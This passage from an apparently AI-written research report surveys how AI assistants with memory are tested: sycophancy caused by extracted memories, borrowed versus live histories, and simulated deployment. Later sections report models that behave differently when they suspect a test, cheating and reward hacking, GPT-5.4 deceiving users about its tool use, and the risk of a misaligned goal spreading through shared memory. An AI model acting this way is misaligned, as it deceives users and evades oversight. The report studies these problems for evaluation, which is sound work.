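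The first and last rows differ by 25.5 points. Changing only the content adds 14.3 points when both versions appear as chat history and 9.8 when both appear as memories. Changing only the presentation adds 15.7 points when the content is the conversation and 11.2 when it is the memories. The two factors are about equally important on these dilemmas. Bensal and colleagues call extraction the primary culprit, a claim that the science and medicine results support better than the moral ones do.

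#### The missing correction

The extracted notes often left out what the assistant had said. In one conversation, a mother argued that changing a diaper can wait if the baby isn't upset, and the assistant disagreed. Mem0 stored her view without the assistant's objection, and the model then switched to the wrong answer.

The researchers tested this by changing how the assistant behaved in the conversation. When GPT-5.2 received the conversation as chat turns, its moral sycophancy rate was 15.5% if the assistant had supported the user's view and 5.3% if it had firmly challenged that view. With Mem0, the two rates were nearly equal at 43.7% and 42.1%. With Zep, which stores memories as a graph and often keeps what the assistant said, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. Mem0 evidently recorded the user's change of mind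 but not the assistant's argument.

The effect of a summary depends on what it keeps, and shortening the conversation was not in itself the problem. When GPT-5.2 wrote summaries of different lengths, sycophancy did not rise steadily as they got shorter, and at every length it stayed below the rate with extracted memories. Summaries that kept both speakers' positions in 15% to 25% of the original length gave a sycophancy rate of 12.8%, compared with 41.0% for Mem0. Summaries are not safe in general, though, because they also caused some of the violations by the office agents that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested.

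In another variant, the researchers relabeled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would process them too. The rate fell to 20.3%, but the notes attributed both positions to the user. So a memory can lead to safer answers even when it describes the user less accurately.

If a tester pastes in the old conversation with the invented user who has diabetes, the model can read the assistant's warning about long fasts and insulin. A product that extracts notes about the user may keep only her belief in fasting, without the assistant's warning. The pasted transcript would then make the assistant look safer than it is.

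A transcript gives no such protection if nobody in it corrects the user. This may be why the full dialogue raised sycophancy on objective facts in MemSyco-Bench, where the simulated assistant was not given the target answer or told to correct mistaken beliefs.

### When a pasted transcript is a poor substitute

A transcript can reasonably stand in for memory when a product retrieves passages from old chats, as Claude's search does. But the tester should present the passages as the product does, as search results rather than as earlier turns of the current conversation.

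A transcript is a poor stand-in for a product's memory when the product stores short notes about the user, tells the model to use them, or retrieves only part of what it has stored. It can also fail when the history is so long that the model stops giving sensible answers, as happened with Llama 4 Scout. The error can go in either direction. Transcripts would have understated the effect of a profile on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 33 points and overstated it on Llama by 31.

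Testers can separate the causes by keeping the model, the probe and the source conversation the same and changing one thing at a time.

| Factor | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Length | No context against unrelated text as long as the transcript |
| Presentation | The transcript as chat turns against the same transcript in the place where the product puts memories |
| Content | The transcript against the extracted memories, both in that place |
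| The assistant's side | The transcript with and without the assistant's replies |
| Instruction | The same memories with and without the product's instruction to use them |
| The user's own details | The user's profile against another user's, with the same instruction |

If the budget doesn't cover all of these, the four most useful runs are probably the transcript and the memories, each with and without the instruction, all in the same part of the prompt. These runs supply the missing $s(P,0)$ and also $s(T,1)$, the rate for a transcript with the instruction. If the instruction raises both rates by 30 points, it is the main problem whatever the memory contains, and the developer can start by rewriting it. If it raises the rate by 30 points for the memories but not at all for the transcript, the harm comes from the memories and the instruction together, and the developer could try changing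 either one.

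## Experiments that compare borrowed replies with the assistant's own

Live sessions take time and money, so testers often record one set of conversations and feed it to every assistant they want to compare. Most of those assistants then have a history full of replies they didn't write. This may not matter much if the user's words determine what ends up in memory. If the assistant's replies matter too, a borrowed history could make an assistant look safer or more dangerous than it is.

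To settle the question for safety, researchers would need to build memories for the same users by seeding, replay and live accumulation, then send the same probes to each version. A search found no safety study that does this. The available comparisons mostly measure recall or task success, and most use single conversations with no memory system. One OpenAI study measures unsafe behavior but doesn't compare ways of building memory.

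### How AMemGym builds a history

Cheng and colleagues ran the closest comparison for memory with AMemGym, which measures how well an assistant recalls a user whose circumstances keep changing. They prepare each user by working backward from the questions they will ask later:

1. They draw a profile from a public collection of 100,000 synthetic personas.
2. GPT-4.1 writes ten questions for that user and identifies the facts on which a good answer depends. Advice on training for a race, for example, might depend on the user's fitness and free time. Each fact can take only a few set values.
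3. GPT-4.1 plans how the facts change over ten steps, with a life event to explain each step. The researchers therefore know the user's true situation at every point.
4. GPT-4.1 writes an opening message for each session, which reveals a few of the current facts indirectly.
5. GPT-4.1 writes a different answer to each question for every combination of the relevant facts. The researchers keep an answer only if a model can tell which combination it fits.

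In a live session, GPT-4.1 plays the user after the opening message, drawing on the profile, the current facts and the conversation so far. The standard version has 20 users, each with about 47 sessions divided into 11 periods. After every period the assistant answers all ten multiple-choice questions, which makes 2,200 answers per assistant.

The researchers convert accuracy into a memory score:

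$$S_{\text{memory}} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S$ is the assistant's accuracy, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $S_{\text{max}}$ is the assistant's accuracy when it receives the correct facts along with the question. A score of 0 means the assistant did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well from memory as when it was given the facts. The formula separates forgetting from poor reasoning, since an assistant that reasons badly also has a lower $S_{\text{max}}$.

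### Recall after someone else's conversations

For the fixed arm, Cheng and colleagues reused the conversations in which GPT-4.1 had been the assistant. The other assistants updated their memories from these conversations and then answered the same questions about the same users.

The table shows seven of the ten setups that used GPT-4.1 mini to write replies. In most of them, a model extracts notes from the conversation, stores them outside the prompt and retrieves the closest matches to each new message.

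| Setup | Own replies | Borrowed replies | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes, 30 retrieved | .291 | .253 | 1st to 4th |
| Extracted notes, 10 retrieved | .275 | .273 | 3rd to 1st |
| Extracted notes, 30 retrieved, updated less often | .262 | .229 | 4th to 7th |
| Extracted notes, 50 retrieved | .251 | .248 | 6th to 5th |
| Original messages, 30 retrieved | .227 | .241 | 8th to 6th |
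| Whole conversation in the prompt | .203 | .198 | 9th to 10th |
| Notes kept in the prompt | .172 | .199 | 10th to 9th |

These differences could lead a developer to choose the wrong settings. In live sessions, retrieving 30 notes worked better than retrieving 10 or 50, but with borrowed conversations, 10 notes scored highest. The best number of recent messages to keep in the prompt also changed, from four in live sessions to eight with borrowed conversations.

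Borrowed replies sometimes raised the score. The two memory systems that scored lowest in live sessions, which retrieved original messages or kept their notes in the prompt, both scored higher on GPT-4.1's conversations. A tester therefore can't correct for borrowed replies by adding a fixed amount to every score.

Cheng and colleagues also tested eight models that read the whole conversation instead of using a memory system. Their ranking changed little, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed first, scoring .336 on its own replies and .339 on borrowed ones. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from .269 to .204 and from third place to fifth. GPT-4.1's score couldn't change, because the borrowed conversations were its own.

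#### Why the ranking of memory agents changed more

Cheng and colleagues suggest that an agent's memory operations depend closely on how it converses. A reply that repeats the user's fact may make the memory writer more likely to keep it, while a reply on another subject may produce notes that later compete with that fact in retrieval. A model with the whole conversation in its prompt can still read the user's message, whoever wrote the reply.

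This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that memory agents are more sensitive is weaker than it appears from the rankings. The average change in score was about .014 for the ten setups in the first comparison and .018 for the eight plain models. The memory agents' scores were closer together to begin with, so smaller changes reordered them.

Some of the changes may also be due to chance, and the comparison table has no margins of error. If all 2,200 answers were independent, the standard error of one score would be about .016. But the answers come from only 20 users, which increases the uncertainty, although asking the same questions in both arms removes some of it. The best agent's drop from .291 to .253 is therefore suggestive, but changes of a few thousandths are too small to distinguish from chance.

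AMemGym may also understate the effect of an assistant's own behavior. The opening messages in both arms contain the important facts, so even an assistant that asks no questions receives them.

### When the user has reacted to another model

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a borrowed conversation passes on. Their benchmark uses single conversations in which the user's requirements change, and checks whether the last reply accounts for all of them. It measures task success and involves no memory between sessions.

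In one scenario, a beginner wants an inventory tracker in Excel. The user gradually adds barcode scanning, a connection to a payment system, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting, then asks for a timeline to build everything within a couple of months. A reply passes if it points out that this has become a major software project and rejects the timeline. One model's reply acknowledged the complexity but still planned the work month by month, so it failed.

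The simulated user in these conversations reacts to the assistant. The program checks the assistant's latest reply for questions, omissions and violated constraints. It then uses a set of rules to select whether the user should correct the assistant, supply missing information or add a requirement, and a language model writes the user's message accordingly.

Chen and colleagues compared this live method with three cheaper ones on the same 200 test cases.

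| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Only the last reply, after a recorded dialogue | 32.5% |
| Recorded user messages, with new assistant replies | 35.0% |
| Live simulated user | 36.5% |
| User messages generated from fixed templates | 43.5% |

The templates probably made the task easier because they stated every requirement plainly, whereas a simulated user may paraphrase one or leave it out. The recorded conversations look like good substitutes for live ones, since their pass rates were within four points of the live result.

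#### Reversals that averages conceal

An average can stay the same while individual results change in both directions. To look for such changes, the researchers selected scenarios where one model had passed in its live conversation and another had failed. They gave the model that had failed either the user's messages from the other model's conversation or the whole dialogue up to the last reply. They also did the reverse, giving the failed conversation to the model that had passed.

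| What the tested model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes with the model's own recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other model's whole dialogue | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

About half of the verdicts changed to match the other model's even when the tested model wrote all of its own replies. The only borrowed material was the user's messages, which responded to the other model. If that model warned early that the Excel project was getting too large, the user may have defended the plan or asked about the cost. Those messages would then steer the tested model toward the same problem.

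Borrowing the user's messages had the larger effect, and borrowing the assistant's replies as well added a smaller one. Testers who reuse recorded user messages but let the new assistant write its own replies therefore remove only part of the other model's influence.

These percentages don't measure how often a borrowed conversation would change an ordinary verdict, because the researchers chose only cases where the two models disagreed. The sample also seems small, since the reported percentages would fit 48 pairs in each direction. The control reused a conversation that the tested model had already been through, so it was bound to stay close to the original. A second live conversation with the same model would be a better baseline, because it would show how many verdicts change when nothing is borrowed.

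Still, the gap between the controls and the borrowed conversations is very large, which suggests that the choice of source model matters in a safety test. Conversations with a cautious assistant could hide a failure in a less cautious model, and those with a careless assistant could cause a failure that the tested model would have avoided.

### The effect of a model's own earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, had a simulated user reveal 627 tasks piece by piece to five models. The tasks included writing code, solving math problems and querying a database. The researchers then kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

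Across 2,973 conversations, removing the earlier replies raised the average score from .550 to .577, an increase of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041). Scores rose by .223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by .133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by .149, while the other four models' averages rose. Earlier replies may help with coding because they contain drafts the model can build on, though the study doesn't establish this.

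On the tasks with only right or wrong answers, the net gain was under 6%, even though 26% of the results changed. Of the 595 answers that were originally wrong, 303 became right, while 195 of the 1,329 that were originally right became wrong.

#### Checks on length and chance

Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the prompt, which could affect performance by itself. The researchers tested this on 264 conversations by comparing the one-word replacement with filler as long as the original replies. The gains were almost the same, at .069 and .068, so prompt length probably doesn't explain the result.

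Some answers would have changed anyway when regenerated, so the researchers ran a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B in which they regenerated the last reply without editing the history. Removing the earlier replies raised the average score by .358 compared with this control. This increase is much larger than the overall effect because the 40 conversations came from cases where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once.

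The researchers also took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. A replacement improved the final score at 31.5% of positions, made it worse at 10.8% and left it unchanged at the rest. The effect of replacing a reply had almost nothing to do with how close it was to the end, so a tester can't remove the influence of borrowed replies by replacing only the most recent ones.

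Individual results were not very stable, even at temperature 0, which should remove most randomness. The researchers took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 17 conversations, whether the replacement helped, hurt or did nothing varied across the three runs. A tester who compares a live history with a borrowed one therefore needs to run both more than once.

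Li and colleagues replace a model's replies with "Acknowledged" to isolate how those replies affect its later answers when the user doesn't react to the change. Another model's reply might do more harm or more good than this neutral substitute. Their conversations also had no memory writer, so the study doesn't show which effects would last into a new session.

The next table sets out what each comparison changes.

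| Comparison | User's messages | Earlier assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| AMemGym, Cheng and colleagues | Fixed openings, then reactions to GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's |
| TurnFlow, user messages only | Reactions to another model | The tested model's own |
| TurnFlow, whole dialogue | Reactions to another model | The other model's |
| Ate Their Words, Li and colleagues | Recorded from the tested model's own conversation | Neutral filler |

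### Where a fixed transcript came close

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) found much smaller differences between scripted and live conversations. The study tested models that interpret between two people who share no language. In the scripted version, what each person says is fixed in advance, while in the live version, simulated users reply to the translations they receive. A judge checks whether each translation conveys the meaning, purpose and social tone of the original.

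Haznitrama and Oh compared scripted and live conversations for two models and six language pairs. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the live conversations scored higher in all four. They conclude that a script captures most of what live simulation measures at a much lower cost.

That may be true of translation, but several features of the study tend to keep the measured difference small. The conversations had only six turns, and scores were near the top of the scale, around 92% to 94% for these models in the scripted version. The live and scripted conversations were also not matched pairs, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The eight nonsignificant results therefore don't show that the two methods are equivalent.

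An interpreter also has less influence over a conversation than an assistant giving advice, because its job is to pass on what someone else said. It may hardly need the history. When the researchers gave one of the models its earlier translations, its scores rose by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the language pair. If a model's own history adds so little, replacing it with another probably won't change much.

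#### The case for a fixed history

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models call software tools during conversations. It uses fixed histories partly because a user simulated live can make mistakes that obscure the model's performance. People wrote both sides of each conversation, and the tested model had to produce the next tool call. Every model faced the same situation, so the researchers could compare each call directly with a correct one.

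The correct history can also help the model. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, though this pattern is uncertain because only 25 examples had more than ten user turns. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from the good examples in the earlier turns. In a live conversation, it would have had to build on its own mistakes.

Borrowed turns can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models can recognize replies they didn't write and often return to their usual behavior without mentioning it.

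#### OpenAI's test against real misbehavior rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that borrowed histories can work in safety evaluations. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, including producing disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. They used these rates to predict the newer model's behavior, then compared the predictions with its behavior in actual use after release.

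Across three model releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Williams and colleagues then separated two possible sources of error for GPT-5.4. They measured the effect of borrowed histories by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 in the same test environment. They measured the effect of the environment by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in actual use with those it gave in the test when continuing its own conversations.

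The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

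That remaining error reflects both changes in what users asked about and the effect of the older model's replies. An error of 2.5 is too large to estimate a rare harm precisely, but it can be small enough to show whether a harm is common. In preliminary experiments, simulating more than one new reply did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The histories came from a closely related model, which probably helped. The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The older replies may explain part of this difference, but users' requests had changed too.

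These results are consistent with the reversals in TurnFlow. Williams and colleagues measured average rates across huge numbers of ordinary conversations, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Chen and colleagues looked at individual cases in which two models had already behaved differently. A borrowed history may therefore be good enough for estimating how often a close successor misbehaves, but poor for determining whether a particular user would receive a dangerous reply.

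### Histories in which earlier behavior shapes later memory

The OpenAI method tests one new reply at a time, so it can't show how small differences build up over months of memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that invented memories may miss this buildup even if testers can create as many as a real system would hold. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, is concerned with AI systems that share a long-term memory across many tasks.

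The argument starts with a system that almost always behaves well. On a rare occasion, it adopts an unwanted goal and writes a note encouraging later sessions to adopt it too. Some of those sessions write further notes. Notes that lead the system to preserve or repeat them become more common, while others disappear. After a long deployment, memory could contain ideas that were very rare at the start. A tester who writes memories in advance cannot know which ones would have survived.

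A simple model shows why length could matter. Suppose each session that reads such a note leaves an average of $r$ similar notes for later sessions, and each of these is read once. After $k$ rounds, one original note has produced an average of

$$N_k = r^k$$

notes. If $r$ is 1.2, there will be about 38 after 20 rounds. If $r$ is 0.9, there will be about 0.12, so the idea will usually have died out. A test of one session could easily fail to distinguish these two values. (The numbers are made up, and in a real system $r$ would change as the rest of memory changed.)

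Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says no clear examples exist. But the same reasoning applies to more ordinary problems. In PASB, for instance, agents that had gone along with a user's dubious claim relied on it later far more often than agents that had challenged it. If an agent that relies on the claim then writes another note supporting it, the error could become harder to correct with every session.

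In their office-agent experiments, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history and found that content mattered more than order. This result does not contradict Redwood's argument about how a system's past behavior determines the content of its memory, because the experiment used fixed incoming messages, so earlier replies could not affect which messages came later.

Both claims can be true. If content matters most, memories copied from a real account could reproduce much of the behavior seen in that account. But a model that nobody has used yet has no such account, so the tester has to either guess what its memory would contain or run the sessions.

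Seeding can still help to study the process. Redwood suggests seeding an artificial memory with notes that express an unwanted goal and testing whether they spread. A tester could plant one note, run live sessions and count how many later notes repeat the idea. This would estimate $r$ for that note, but not how likely the system is to write such a note unprompted.

The experiments above support only the first part of the causal chain. They show that earlier replies can change later ones within a conversation, and perhaps what an agent recalls after dozens of sessions. None of them shows that the difference between live and borrowed histories grows as the history gets longer.

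A direct test could use AMemGym's method of preparing users, with safety probes in place of its recall questions. Researchers would run live sessions with the tested assistant and replay another assistant's sessions with the same users. They would then send the probes to snapshots taken after 10, 50 and 100 sessions. They would need at least two live runs per user to measure how much live histories differ. If the gap between live and borrowed histories grew faster than the gap between two live runs, that would be good evidence that a borrowed history becomes a worse substitute over time.

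## Tests in real product accounts and the realism of invented histories

Most of the experiments described so far sent text to a model through an API, an interface that lets a program submit a prompt and receive a reply. The tester writes everything the model reads, including the memories. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude uses a larger system, in which the company's software selects what to store, what to retrieve and which instructions to add. It may also apply safeguards that the API lacks. A test in a product account runs all these parts together, but the tester can see and control much less.

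### What a reconstructed memory prompt misses

To imitate a product through the developer interface, testers need to know what its memory prompt looks like. PersistBench and CIMemories both based theirs on ChatGPT's. One way to find out is to ask the product. In *llm-memory*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison passes on a request from May 2025 that told ChatGPT to print everything under headings such as "Helpful User Insights". He reports that it returned a very detailed summary. Because a model wrote that summary, it may omit or alter details, and OpenAI has since replaced the memory system it described.

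Small details of the prompt can matter. Shlok Khemani, whose reverse-engineering of AI products Willison quotes, found in 2025 that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. A tester who pasted in both sides would have included the assistant's corrections, which the product left out. Bensal and colleagues found that such corrections can greatly reduce sycophancy.

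Even a model's developer can fail to reproduce the product's software in a test. Williams and colleagues suspect that their worst predictions for GPT-5.4, such as the one for calculator hacking, were wrong mainly because the test generated replies through different software from the product's. They have since fixed this. Most of their estimates were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

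Testing each part separately can also miss a problem that appears only when the parts run together. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said, in an explanation Willison quotes, that it had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and the company's offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI later found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

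A failure in a product account shows that a user could receive the harmful reply. To find the cause, the tester usually has to go back to the developer interface, where they can change one memory without changing anything else.

### Four ways to load an account

| Method | What it exercises | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant to remember a fact | Saving on request, retrieval and the reply | The decision to save a fact unprompted |
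| Edit the stored memory | Retrieval and the reply | The product's own selection and wording |
| Import a list of memories | The import process, retrieval and the reply | The conversations behind the memories |
| Hold sessions over several days | Every step from conversation to reply | The variety of months of real use |

The quickest way to create a memory is to ask the product for one. The tester types "Remember that I have diabetes and take insulin" and checks what was saved. But almost all of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied were created without such a request, so this test leaves out how memories are usually created. The diabetes example may also fail on a default Claude account, which doesn't save health topics.

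Editing stored memories is the closest a tester can get to seeding in a product account. This works best with Claude's topic files, because the tester can read and change each one. In ChatGPT, the tester can correct the summary, but a background process keeps rewriting the memory state and may change the correction before the probe. With any of these methods, the tester should therefore save a copy of the visible memories just before sending the probe.

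A tester can add many facts at once by importing them. In March 2026 Anthropic offered a feature for moving memories to Claude from another assistant, and Willison pointed out that it consists of a prompt. The user gives this prompt to the old assistant, which lists everything it has stored, with dates where available and the user's own words where possible. The user then gives the list to Claude. A tester could write such a list for an invented user, with dates spread over a year, but would still need to check which entries and dates Claude kept.

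Holding real sessions is the only method in the table that tests whether the product detects the diagnosis in an ordinary conversation. The sessions have to take place over several days if the product updates its memory daily or rewrites it over time. They also have to be live, because consumer apps normally don't let testers write the assistant's replies, though testers can still script the user's messages.

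Probes can contaminate the account. Suppose the invented user asks for a seven-day fasting plan and Claude refuses. In a later session, Claude may find that conversation by search and become more cautious. Researchers who run their own memory software avoid this with read-only snapshots. With consumer accounts, the nearest equivalent is to prepare several with the same history and use each for one probe.

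### The lack of published account tests

A search found no published safety test by a watchdog, researcher or journalist that built up memory in consumer accounts over several sessions. This report therefore has no figures for the number of accounts, the length of testing or the difference in results from a fresh account.

The nearest examples are two informal episodes on Willison's own ChatGPT account, neither of which was a safety test. In one, he asked the model o3 where an ambiguous photograph of his neighborhood was taken, but had to start again when he realized that o3 could tell from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, California. In the other, he asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being there. The explanation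 is plausible, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Repeating the request on a fresh account would have been a better check.

A fresh-account control has to run at the same time as the test because products change. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of the variation within a single model. A watchdog that tested fresh accounts in January and accounts with memory in March could mistake a change in the product for an effect of memory.

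### Whether models recognize a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by having separate calls to GPT-5.2 classify each conversation. They also used automated monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how people oversee it.

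| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a regenerated last reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
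| AIME (competition math) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows what the model can recognize when asked, and the other two show what it considers unprompted. The gap is widest for the math problems, which GPT-5.2 almost always recognized but seldom connected with oversight. Its classifications relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

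A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it suspects a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model could have suspected a test less often or just mentioned its suspicion less often. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about oversight was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in a test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model doesn't always express this awareness.

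Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

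#### Suspicion can change the result in either direction

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

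Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but naming an objective shifted performance substantially, in one direction if the objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

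The same invented history could make the assistant look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the model thinks the test measures. That belief may therefore matter more than whether the model suspects a test. If the fasting request looks like a test of medical caution, the assistant may refuse more readily than it would with a real user. If a list of memories makes the request look like a test of personalization, the assistant may try to use every memory, including the one about her faith in fasting.

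Telling a model that its user is real doesn't reliably prevent it from identifying a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), a system prompt told models that they were in deployment, but the probability that they indicated a test still ranged from 15% to 55%. An empty system prompt produced similar or higher probabilities. The style of the prompts apparently made the test recognizable.

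### Inserted replies and invented memories

A model may also detect that a history is replayed if the assistant's turns differ from what it would write. Wang and colleagues asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted replies that contradicted the models' usual answers. They then asked the models whether someone else had supplied any of the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged an untouched conversation. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, the model often returned to its usual answer without identifying the turn as foreign.

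In more realistic transcripts, recognition depended heavily on the material. Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own coding work from other models' fairly well but performed near chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Some of this apparent skill came from accidental formatting differences. The test software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. When researchers only asked models to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

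These results concern inserted replies and may not carry over to seeded memories, because a list of facts about a user contains no assistant turns whose style could seem foreign. A search found no study that measures whether models recognize seeded memories as invented, or whether suspecting this changes their answers. Invented memories could still give a test away if they all bear on the same question, include no irrelevant details or describe an improbably eventful life. The probe may also look like a test even if the memories are convincing.

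The UK AI Security Institute's work on coding agents suggests how to separate these causes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes the realism of the task from the realism of the environment, and uses Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff as examples of real use. The researchers show a model two transcripts and ask which is the test, or load one transcript and ask about it afterward.

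A tester could pair real or invented memories with either a real user's question or a test probe, which gives four versions. If the model's suspicion rises only with the test probe, more realistic invented memories won't reduce it. The tester should wait until the model has answered before asking whether it suspected a test, since asking earlier could create the suspicion. The tester would need a separate comparison to find out whether suspicious and unsuspicious runs differ in safety.

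In a product account, unlike a blank one, earlier tests can affect later ones through memory. If a tester sends twenty safety probes from one account, the memory writer may record that the user likes to test AI systems, and later replies would then reflect a real memory of an unusual user.

### Histories from real users

Testers can avoid many of these clues by starting from real conversations. In the table above, GPT-5.2 classified conversations with a regenerated reply as tests about as rarely as it did untouched ones. But Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice an older model's replies.

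The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. That permission is broader than the consent to a particular study that the students gave Jain and colleagues when they chatted through a research website. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can use WildChat, whose users agreed to the publication of their chats. Tests based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time when predicting which of two models would behave better.

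Regenerating a reply with a new model leaves the older model's influence on the earlier turns. A user who writes "make the second option cheaper" is responding to options that the new model might never have offered. How serious this is depends on how many user messages rely on the older model's replies. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 36.4% of user turns in longer conversations are self-contained, and many follow-ups need only the previous turn or the user's own earlier messages.

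Memory makes the reconstruction harder. Williams and colleagues don't mention stored memories, so their results provide little evidence about whether the method works for users who have them. To regenerate a reply from July, a tester would need the memory state from that time, because today's would give the model information from after that reply. If the assistant can search old chats, the tester would also have to restore the set of chats that was available to search at the time.

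The OpenAI researchers solved a similar problem for coding agents. They had a language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked them. A dated copy of the user's memories and old chats could serve the same purpose in a memory test.

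Removing identifying details can also remove information the test depends on. A rare illness, an employer and a small town may together identify someone, but replacing the illness with a common one changes which advice is dangerous.

Rare combinations of facts are also hard to find in real histories. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Few users will have diabetes, take insulin, believe in long fasts and ask for a seven-day plan, so a tester may have to add some of these facts to a real history. For example, a volunteer could donate thirty ordinary memories, and the tester could add the diagnosis and the belief. The tester would then invent only the two facts under study, and the other memories would be real.

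## Cost, repeatability and statistical precision

One invented user is enough to show that an assistant can fail, but estimating how often it fails takes many. Each extra user costs from a fraction of a cent to more than ten dollars, depending on how the tester builds that user's history.

### What each method costs

Cheng and colleagues published a detailed budget for live sessions in AMemGym. The figures below are for one simulated user with about 47 sessions.

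| Item | Cost | Does replay avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the profile, questions and timeline | $0.40 | No |
| GPT-4.1 as the simulated user | $0.17 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 as the tested model | About $13 | Partly |

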